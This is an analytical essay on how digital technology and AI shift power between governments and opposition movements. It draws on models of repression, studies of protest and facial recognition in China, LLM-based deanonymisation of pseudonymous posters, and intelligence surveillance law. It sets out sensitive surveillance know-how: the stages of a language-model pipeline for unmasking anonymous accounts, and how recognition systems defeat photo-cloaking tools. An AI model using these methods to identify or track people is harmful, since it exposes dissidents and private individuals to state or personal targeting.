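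| Cost of each activity (c = k) | Chance that the government stops the group (r) | Chance that the group wins if not stopped (p) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Cutting the costs of organising and repression equally helps the opposition at first and the government later. When both costs are high, the government hardly represses, so the opposition keeps most of what it gains from cheaper organising. Once repression is common, further cuts mostly increase it. The government is most likely to fall when the two costs, c and k, are both about 1.73. As they drop from there to 1, the opposition works harder but its chances get worse. Below 1, its effort falls too.

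This is only an illustration, using the functions that are easiest to solve and percentages that don't describe any actual country. Dragu and Lupu show a weaker general result, that the chance of downfall need not move steadily in either direction. Their own numerical example has the same form and turning point as this one. An observer can't use the model to determine which side of the turning point a real country is on.

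In the table, a group that gets past the police wins 40 per cent of the time whether costs are 2 or 0.5, but the government's overall risk falls from 32 per cent at the higher cost to 8 per cent at the lower. A researcher who compared only the movements that formed would miss this fall and conclude that technology had made no difference, because the comparison leaves out the groups that never formed.

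*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a shorter article by Dragu and Lupu for a general audience, applies this argument to the record on human rights. Killings and torture by governments have declined worldwide. Better laws and norms may be responsible, but governments may also have learned to prevent the protests they would otherwise have put down violently. The article notes that Egypt's government under Mubarak was poor at digital surveillance and censorship when protesters brought it down in 2011. The Sisi government has invested heavily in both, and Egypt had seen no comparable movement in the decade before Dragu and Lupu wrote. They suggest that prevention may be part of the reason, though a single case can't support a much stronger conclusion.

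### Tools for one side only

Suppose that both costs start at 1, and that a new technology cuts one or both of them to a quarter.

| Cost of repression (c) | Cost of organising (k) | r | p | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

If only organising becomes cheaper, the government is *less* likely to fall than before. It is still worse off, as Proposition 6 requires, because it now spends so much on repression. Its payoff drops from 0.625 to 0.52. The opposition's payoff drops too, from 0.125 to 0.08. The opposition would do better if it could convince the government that it would not make full use of the tool, but the government has no reason to believe that. (From a higher starting cost the opposition does gain. If c stays at 1 and k falls from 4 to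 1, the government's risk rises from 16 to 25 per cent.)

The last two rows bear on the argument that everybody should have AI because the state will have it anyway. Here the government already has cheap repression, and an equally large cut in the opposition's costs reduces the government's risk from 4 to 1 per cent. This result depends on the government being able to raise repression as far as it likes. Suppose instead that a law, a budget or a shortage of willing officers keeps r at 80 per cent or below. Cheaper organising then raises p from 20 to 80 per cent, and because the government can't respond with more repression, its risk rises from 4 to 16 per cent and the opposition gains from having the same tool.

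Dragu and Lupu's model includes a maximum level of repression, but their results cover cases where the government stays below it. They also suggest reading the model in reverse, with legal limits making repression harder. In the table, raising c from 0.25 back to 1 while organising stays easy increases the government's risk from 1 to 16 per cent. So in this example, private tools help people much more when their government faces limits on how it can use its own tools.

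### Which technologies governments let in

An authoritarian government that can choose will admit technologies that make repression easier and keep out those that mainly help its opponents. Dragu and Lupu therefore infer that a technology probably makes such a government safer if the government promoted it when it could have blocked it. Blocking a technology is evidence that it would make the government less safe. Early in its full-scale war in Ukraine, the Russian government restricted Twitter and Facebook. Dragu and Lupu think it did so partly to stop people from coordinating protests.

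The test works badly when a technology also makes the country richer. Autocrats have long faced a dilemma over such technology, because growth wins them support but the technology may also help their opponents. They also struggle to know how much support they have, since frightened people pretend to be loyal. In 1988, for example, Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on his rule in Chile that he expected to win, but he lost.

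Dragu and Lupu argue that digital communication can ease both problems, as older technology could not. Landline telephones were good for business, but monitoring everyone's calls would have cost far too much. State radio was easy to control but revealed little about what listeners thought. When messages pass through a few central systems in searchable form, a government can leave the network running, read people's complaints and remove only the posts that might bring people together. Dragu and Lupu cite research suggesting that the Chinese government uses the internet in this way.

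### What the model leaves out

In an online appendix, Dragu and Lupu relax the assumption that each side's effort is hidden from the other. They let one side move first and the other see a noisy signal of what it did. The results hold even when the noise is slight. The opposition has already worked out how much the government will repress, so it attributes any surprising signal to noise. The government therefore gains nothing by repressing more to influence the opposition.

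With both costs at 1, a government that could show its exact level of repression in advance would raise r from 50 to 67 per cent. The opposition would cut p to 33 per cent, and the chance of downfall would drop from 25 to 11 per cent. This large jump between slightly blurred and perfect visibility comes from assuming that the players calculate perfectly. Real people presumably do react to the cameras they see, which gives governments a reason to advertise some of their surveillance while hiding the rest.

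The assumption of a single opposition seems to me more doubtful than that of hidden effort, 

because an opposition consists of many people who decide separately whether to take a risk. Each may hope that others will do the work, and each is safer in a larger crowd. A small change in cost can then have no effect for a long time and a large one later, whereas the model's opposition adjusts smoothly. The government is also a single player in the model, with officers who carry out orders at a price, although real security forces can refuse.

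In the model, the government can also respond only by repressing. Real governments make concessions too, and most people who organise want something smaller than a new government, like the tenant who wants to save her building. According to Dragu and Lupu, most protests in China involve dozens or a few hundred people and target local officials. If easier organising makes officials give way on a demolition, people have gained something that the government's chance of falling does not measure.

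### Phones, social networks and protest

Several studies have found that communication technology increased protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, compared mobile phone coverage with protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Coverage and protest could rise together without one causing the other, for example because both are common in cities. To address this, they used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment. They found that places with a lot of lightning got coverage later, but that lightning had no connection with protest before phones arrived.

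Phones increased protest only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking time off work. According to *Liberation Technology*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the study, when economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none. The effect was larger in countries that were not democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media. About half of the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

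These phones were mostly good for calls and text messages. Later research that the summary cites found that mobile internet lowered confidence in governments worldwide and hurt incumbents at elections, so the effect did not end with the older networks. Governments let phones spread anyway, and Manacorda and Tesei think they did so for the economic benefits.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the protests that followed fraud in Russia's December 2011 parliamentary election. VK, the country's largest social network, started among students at Saint Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. The first users told friends and relatives at home, so cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users in 2011. Cities that had sent more students a few years earlier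 or later did not. In the original estimates, a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry find one another. Protests were smaller or rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, although both networks carried news of the fraud. VK did not turn people against the government. In cities with more users, the ruling party got more votes, and in a survey weeks before the election people were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK's effect on protest appeared only above a certain number of users, which fits the doubt that the opposition adjusts smoothly.

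The figures of 4.6 points and 19 per cent need some caution because they come from before a correction. The *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) reports that a coding mistake had given 58 of the study's 625 cities the wrong coordinates. With the right ones, two control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg, became almost identical, and the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use was no longer statistically significant. The corrigendum treats this as a technical problem caused by including two nearly identical variables. Using driving distances instead restored the link and left the results "qualitatively unchanged". Even before that change, the corrected data still showed more protests in cities with more of Durov's fellow students, so the direction of the effect looks fairly safe.

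Both studies are consistent with Dragu and Lupu's model, which also predicts more protest while repression is expensive, as listening to a continent's phone calls was. Activists often learn to use a new tool before officials do, so a study of the first few years will tend to cover the period when only activists are using it. But neither study tests whether the advantage later passes to the state. Testing that requires evidence on what happens after governments buy tools of their own.

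### Facial recognition in China

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a database of world news to collect 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, and identified those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

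Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest preceded a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases, which had risen little beforehand. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest that weather could predict. A statistical procedure selected the predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, and thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China was among the best. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred splits was 0.24. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

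Measuring whether the systems worked is harder. Places buy facial recognition in response to unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and tested whether it had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. They found that an extra standard deviation of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by more than half where police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

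The estimated reduction of a quarter applies to the weather's effect on protests, not to the number of protests. The evidence is also not overwhelming, as two of the four main estimates for facial recognition are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several of these. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, and neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats. Because these differ in how sensitive they are, they take the similarity as a sign that censorship of the news reports does not explain the effect. In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja says the findings suggest that "the technology is effective in chilling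 unrest".

The purchases after unrest match the half of Dragu and Lupu's mechanism in which a government answers more opposition with more repression. Unrest may have dropped because police stopped people who tried to organise, or because people no longer tried. The data can't separate these explanations.

Facial recognition also changed police hiring. A year after buying it, departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. If this continues, repression will need fewer officers on the street, which leaves fewer people who might refuse to take part.

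In the model, technology comes from outside, but in China, spending on repression helped to fund its development. Companies that won a security contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The contracts gave companies money and access to large amounts of government data, which they could use to develop other products. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other facial-recognition companies lost out, although they could not tell whether the boom drew talent and money away from other fields.

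People in China may therefore get better consumer software from the same spending that makes it harder for them to protest, so they would be better off in absolute terms but lose power relative to the state. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also note that the cycle could break down, for instance if entrepreneurs begin to fear that the state will seize their companies.

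### Exports of surveillance technology

Companies that won these security contracts also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similarly restive places. That is a large change for an industry in which exporting was rare. So one government's spending on repression can make repression cheaper for another government that has no AI industry of its own.

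*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements and news reports to compile 1,636 AI trade deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

The average strong democracy in the sample made 18.2 deals for surveillance AI, against 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. But after allowing for how much other advanced technology a country imports, such as robots and genetic equipment, autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI than strong democracies do. They also make more deals with China than with the United States, averaging 2.2 against 0.8, while strong democracies average 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States.

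Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had unrest. Chinese cities did something similar after protests. The countries' imports had not been rising before the unrest, and the pattern did not appear for other technologies or in mature democracies. But the imports coincided with a wider decline in political institutions, so they may have been part of a crackdown that would have happened anyway.

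A count of deals shows little about how governments use what they buy. The data include a security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao and software that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' money. American companies may also announce fewer of their sales to autocracies, though Beraja and colleagues found very similar results when they left the United States out of the comparison.

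Both studies concern facial recognition and end by 2021. A police force that buys such a system can recognise people in a crowd, but it still needs officers to read what those people write and work out who is organising whom. That work has since become much cheaper.

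## How AI lowers the cost of identifying and following people

Surveillance takes four steps: collecting data, linking it to a person, interpreting it and acting on it. Suppose the tenant uses a made-up name to post on a neighbourhood forum about how to stop the demolition. The police have to obtain the posts, work out that she wrote them, decide what they mean and act on them. Phones and cameras had already made collecting data easy. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now make linking and interpreting it easy as well. Acting still mostly requires officers, although an official can refuse a visa or add a name to a watch list in minutes.

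### What following someone used to cost

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and used it for 28 days. All nine US Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Justice Alito wrote that long surveillance used to be rare mainly because it was difficult and expensive.

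Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at $50 an hour and assumed that secretly following a car takes five cars, so that one is in place whichever way the suspect turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
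| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper, a transmitter that police hid in or on the car, saved fairly little because two agents still had to drive behind it. Costs collapsed once nobody had to be there. The five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS tracker and about 6,000 times as much as the phone data. (Other phone companies charged more, up to $2,800 for the same period.)

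These figures leave out equipment and, more importantly, the time officers spend reviewing the data they collect. Half an hour a day spent on the phone data, at $50 an hour, would add $700 to a $30 bill. So by 2014 the expensive part of following someone was reading the results, which language models can do.

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when finding them is possible but costs too much. Bankston and Soltani want the law to replace this protection when technology removes it. They argue that courts should treat the use of a new technique as a search if it costs a tenth or less of the old one, though they admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. In terms of Dragu and Lupu's model, this rule would push the cost of repression back up after technology had lowered it.

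### Finding the person behind an account

Deanonymisation means finding the real person behind an anonymous account or record. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts are enough to single most people out. A postcode, a date of birth and a gender identify 87 per cent of Americans, and two researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles. But these methods needed data already organised into tables. To identify someone from ordinary forum posts, somebody had to read them, and investigators did that only for important targets.

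In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be checked. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person.

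The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Of the names it gave, 90 per cent were right (its precision), and it correctly identified 67 per cent of all targets (its recall). Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think the same work could take a human investigator hours. Three hours at Bankston and Soltani's rate would cost $150, well over ten times the agent's cost, which meets their tenfold test.

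The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not linked their accounts to anything. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists, 33 of whom talked about their past research. The agent suggested names for 11 of the 33, and 9 of the names seem to be right, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain.

An agent that uses a web search engine is hard to study because outsiders can't tell how much of the work the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system in separate stages. It starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An officer who has a suspect's name and wants to know what she writes in private faces the same problem.

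1. Extract: a language model turns each user's posts into a short biography, with jobs, places, interests and details the user let slip.
2. Search: a program converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Computers compare such lists very quickly, so the program can narrow 89,000 candidates to the 100 closest.
3. Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model then checks that single match.
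4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives each match a confidence score, and whoever runs the system decides how high a score to require. A stricter threshold produces fewer names and fewer mistakes.

With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of matches were right, a method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1 per cent of the people, while the search stage alone found 4.4 per cent. Adding the reasoning stage, in which a model reads a shortlist carefully, raised this to 45.1 per cent. When the researchers let the stronger model reason for less time, the share found dropped to 36 per cent.

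Adding candidates makes people only a little harder to identify. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million, but nobody has measured either. In this comparison, recall at 99 per cent precision was 33 per cent with 89,000 candidates, so the headline figure of 45.1 per cent may be too high.

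Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The researchers expect real attacks to identify a smaller share of people. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because a system that abstains when its confidence is low shouldn't guess more often on harder profiles.

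Their tests on Reddit, a large discussion site, show that how well the system identifies people depends heavily on what they have posted. In one test, it had to match two sets of each user's posts using only opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In another, the researchers split users' comment histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and the system matched the halves for about a third of users at 99 per cent precision.

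Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their evidence supports this for someone who has spent years discussing her job, her city and her hobbies under one username, but it is weaker for someone who posts rarely and on one subject. The tenant would probably be easy to identify, because the account is about a particular building in a particular street.

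### False alarms

Critics of mass surveillance have long objected that it overwhelms the police with false alarms. Suppose the police screen 10 million people for 100 targets, using a test that detects 99 per cent of targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The test flags 99 targets and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. If an officer takes ten hours to check each flag, the checks take about 101,000 hours, which is a year's work for 39 FBI agents and costs $5 million.

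Now suppose an AI agent checks each flag first, for $4. It clears 99 of every 100 innocent people and keeps 95 of every 100 real targets. This costs about $40,000 and leaves 94 targets and 100 innocent people. Officers can check them in under 2,000 hours, which one officer could work in a year. Running the agent on all 10 million people would cost between $10 million and $40 million, so the police would still need a much cheaper first pass. A quick filter like the search stage above would be the obvious choice.

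The follow-up works this well only if it can catch the first test's mistakes. If a tenth of the false alarms come from an error that both checks share, such as a wrong phone number in a database, then about 1,100 innocent people stay on the list and only 8 per cent of the people on it are targets. The calculation also leaves out the intrusion of cheap checking, since the agent has to look closely at the lives of 10,000 innocent people to clear them.

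The share of flags that are right also depends on how rare the targets are. If the police are looking for people who oppose the government, there may be 100,000 of them among the 10 million. The same test then finds 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,900 other people, so 91 per cent of its flags are right even without a follow-up. The false-alarm objection is therefore a good one against a search for terrorists, but it offers little defence against a search for dissidents, which is the kind people most need protection from.

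Linking accounts raises the same problem, because many accounts have no match in whatever database the police are searching. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it. Let π be the share of accounts that do have a match. Of these accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share W to the wrong person. For the accounts with no match, it names somebody anyway in a share F of cases. Then

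precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Except for the scientists, every account in the tests above had a match, so π was 1 and F did not affect precision. If T is 45 per cent, W is 0.45 per cent and F is 0.5 per cent, precision is 99 per cent when every account has a match, but 47 per cent when only one in a hundred does.

The operator can respond by requiring more confidence in each match. Lermen and colleagues report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9 per cent of the matchable ones at 90 per cent precision. That precision is uncertain, because it requires a false-match rate (F) of about one in a million, and they had only about 5,000 unmatchable accounts to measure it with. The result must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 produced a false match. A true rate of one in 1,700 could also produce no false matches in that sample, and precision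 would then be between 1 and 2 per cent. The researchers say that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, points out that predictions can't be checked the way a match between an account and a person can. If a model flags someone as a likely attacker and no attack happens, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else stopped the person. A police force could therefore use such a system for years without learning its false-alarm rate.

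Mistakes can be hard to undo for the people affected. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says they could lead to a refused immigration application, extra searches at the border, a visit from the police, or a place on a watch list that is nearly impossible to challenge. It also says a human check may not help much, because people tend to accept a computer's output and an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. Language models make this worse because their answers sound confident. One study that Just Security cites found that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were right by between 20 and 60 per cent.

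### What governments are known to do

The US government buys a good deal of its data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended this to much shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar data without a warrant from brokers, who get it from phone apps.

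According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

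In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. An article in Just Security raises a reasonable concern about what happens when the military combines these models with the data it has bought. But the article documents the purchases and the deals separately, and gives no case of a model analysing purchased records about Americans.

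Police and immigration officers buy surveillance as a service too. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes how local police use Flock's cameras to track number plates and ICE uses Palantir's software to find immigrants. Police had to choose a suspect before they attached a GPS tracker like the one in *Jones*, but a number-plate camera records every car that passes, including cars that nobody is interested in yet. Intercept reporter Sam Biddle says that contractors now sell the kind of capability people used to associate with the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

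The data the NSA collects itself is more sensitive than purchased data because it includes what people wrote and said. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect messages from American companies without individual warrants when it targets foreigners abroad. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners also end up in the database. A special court approves the rules for searching it.

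*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how those rules have changed. In 2023 the court let the NSA use machines to identify, label and organise intercepted messages without treating this as a search, as long as the machines don't show the messages to anyone or act on them. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive. Analysts must still start each search themselves and justify it beforehand. The public versions of these rulings are heavily redacted, so the note can only infer that the tools resemble a search engine with a language model inside.

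The note defends the court's approach by arguing that information inside a machine harms nobody until it comes out. The safeguards apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, which leaves a record. Patel thinks they were not designed for models that search by meaning. Asked who is organising a protest, such a model can name someone whose name nobody typed in and whose messages never contain the word "protest". Agencies also replace Americans' names in their reports with labels such as "USP1", but a model may be able to work out who is meant. Patel mostly describes what models could do and documents little actual use.

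On cost, Patel seems to me to have the better of the argument. 

When a machine has already read and labelled every message, an analyst can find with one question what would once have taken a large staff. Rules about when analysts may ask such questions don't limit how much the machine reads. Press reports also suggest some demand for language models in this work. *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, an article by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, quotes reports that Anthropic told the Pentagon it would let the NSA use its model on classified material collected under FISA.

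Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The lapse did not end collection, because the court's existing approvals run until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*, published in August.

Less is public about Britain. The former heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise and to find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, concludes that British agencies probably also use it to map relationships, predict people's movements and pick out targets. The campaign group inferred this from leaks, procurement notices and official statements. Brian Leveson, the judge who oversees surveillance by British police and intelligence agencies, has said that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible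 before, according to Computer Weekly.

An official review from New Zealand, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), is more reassuring. Horsley, the inspector-general of the country's two intelligence agencies, had access to classified details and found both agencies cautious. Neither let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them, and both used it for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts. This should reduce the number of people harmed by AI mistakes. But a shortage of people to sort data used to be one of the main limits on how many people an agency could investigate, and AI weakens that limit even if humans make every final decision.

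### Why the same software gives the state more

Lermen and colleagues used only publicly available models, and they think anyone with moderate resources could do what they did. So the tenant could use an agent to identify who is behind an anonymous account that threatens her, and a stalker could use one to find her. Access to the software is fairly equal, but the state gains more from it because of what it has at the other steps.

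One advantage governments have is the power to demand data from companies. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that American companies must keep supplying messages under Section 702 even after the law has lapsed. Britain can make phone and internet companies keep, for 12 months, records of which websites and apps their customers use. In an early trial, the National Crime Agency used such records to find more than 120 people of interest who had visited websites that existed only to provide images of child abuse. That was a valuable result, and the same search would work on visitors to any other website. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that Parliament has since changed the law to let agencies look up, without independent approval, who is using a website.

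A large budget matters too. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At $1 to $4 a profile, running an AI agent once on the public posts of 100,000 people would cost at most $400,000, about what three FBI agents cost in a year. The Army's agents also infiltrated meetings, which no software can do. The tenant could pay for a handful of profiles, and she would have little use for 100,000 because she wants to save one building.

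Governments can also keep their searches secret, so the people they have profiled never find out and can't correct mistakes. Overseers see more than the public does, but not always enough. The expert panel that advises Leveson on technology has six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, while the three main British intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25. In 2025 the BBC reported that MI5, the domestic security service, had persuaded Leveson's office to change a report by giving it false information.

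The largest difference is still the power to search and arrest. The threat of search or arrest has more effect now that finding the tenant costs so little, because people who think they may be identified can be deterred without a visit. Once the police have her posts, linking and interpreting them may cost less than a cup of coffee, so her best chance of avoiding attention is to keep the police from getting the data.

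## Where individuals can hide from surveillance and where they cannot

Whether people can keep data from the police depends partly on who has to choose a method first, because the side that chooses second can see the other's method and counter it. People who post photos of themselves choose first, and the tools meant to protect those photos have mostly failed for that reason.

### Photos that have to fool every later model

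A face-recognition system turns each photo of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers, as Lermen and colleagues did with biographies. Photos of the same person get similar numbers. To identify a stranger, the system searches a store of named photos for the closest match. Companies build these stores by copying pictures from social media, and some sell searches to the police.

Fawkes, a free program released in July 2020, slightly alters a person's photos before she posts them. The alteration is hardly noticeable, but it greatly changes each photo's embedding, the list of numbers a face recognition system uses to compare faces. A company that copies the altered photos then stores the wrong numbers under her name, so an ordinary picture of her from a street camera should no longer match. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, was released in January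 2021.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no tool that alters photos to defeat facial recognition can protect people for long. It compares two games. In the one-round game, a user alters her photos, a company trains a model on them, and she wins if the model fails to recognise her in an unaltered photo. In the repeated game, she posts new photos every round, the company keeps all the old ones, and both can change their methods as they go.

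Repeated rounds help only the company. Suppose that in round five it finds a model that can recognise her despite the alterations she used in rounds one to four. It can then use those old photos to recognise her for as long as her face stays much the same, whatever she posts later. A model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30. She can improve her method too, but not for photos the company already has, so her alterations have to work against every future model.

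Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, with one celebrity at a time using the tools. An ordinary model misidentified celebrities using the tools between 55 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else. The company can then respond in two ways.

A facial recognition company can adapt to Fawkes and LowKey, which alter people's photos to prevent recognition. Anyone can use these tools, so the company can run them on other people's photos and train its model to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. After this training, the model misidentified people who used the tools no more often than it misidentified the average person. A tool that altered each user's photos in a different, secret way might prevent this, but nobody had designed one.

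Whoever runs the facial recognition can also wait for newer models. An updated version of Fawkes, released in April 2021, fooled the model it targeted every time but failed against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model, that researchers had adapted to faces. The adapted model's error rate on protected people was only 16 per cent. Switching to the new Fawkes did not help people who had already used the old one. When half of someone's photos carried the old alterations and half the new ones, the error rate of the model that the new Fawkes targeted fell to 6 per cent.

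Altered pictures also become less effective against newer models outside face recognition. The researchers altered pictures of everyday objects to fool four models from 2015 working together. The share of pictures with the right label among the models' first five guesses fell from 93 per cent to zero. Another model from late 2015 got 36 per cent of the altered pictures right, and a model from October 2020 got 86 per cent.

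This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect no arms race, in which each side could replace what has stopped working. Their tests used tidy, already cropped photos, which may have made the company's job easier. But they counted only the model's top match, whereas a police officer could look through a list of fifty.

Most people also have older, unaltered photos online, and in the tests a single one was enough to break the protection. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) had proposed a remedy in which volunteers post decoys, pictures altered so that their embeddings land close to the protected person's. A search for her then returns the volunteers' profiles instead. If the volunteers had access to the recognition model, they needed two to four decoys for each of her unaltered photos. More decoys and heavier alterations cut the identification rate to below 10 per cent on a Microsoft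 service they couldn't inspect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that the company could get around decoys too by using only photos from before such tools existed.

Researchers have kept building these tools, but results since 2021 mostly support the argument. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested Fawkes and two other tools against commercial services from Amazon and Face++, which still matched most of the altered photos. The tools had worked against such services when first released, but the services had since improved. The compression that websites apply to uploaded photos also made Fawkes less effective. Image-generating AI has made things worse, because the diffusion models behind it are good at removing protective noise from a picture, as *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) notes.

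Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, measured how much protection survives when someone first tries to restore the original photo. The figures give the share of altered photos that a recognition system still failed to match after three kinds of restoration:

| Tool | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| Chameleon | 70% | 32% | 22% |
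| Zhang and colleagues' own tool | 93% | 87% | 91% |

Their tool did well because they trained it against a simulated restorer. Without that step, its protection after the BINN attack dropped to about 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues claim resistance only to the attacks they tested, but a photo posted today also has to resist the attacks of 2030. The tool in Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, has the same problem. It needs just one picture of the user and on average defeated six existing recognition models more than 85 per cent of the time, but protecting against future models is harder. The paper on *Glaze* (2023), a related program that stops image generators from copying an artist's style, lists being "future-proof" as an inherent challenge.

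These tools can even leave people worse off. Someone who would otherwise have kept her photos offline may post them because she trusts the alterations, and the company can then keep the photos until it is able to defeat those alterations.

### Disguise in front of the camera

A person who disguises her face in the street benefits from acting after the police have installed their recognition system. She can try patterns against similar models at home and go out wearing whichever works best. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this situation favours the person hiding.

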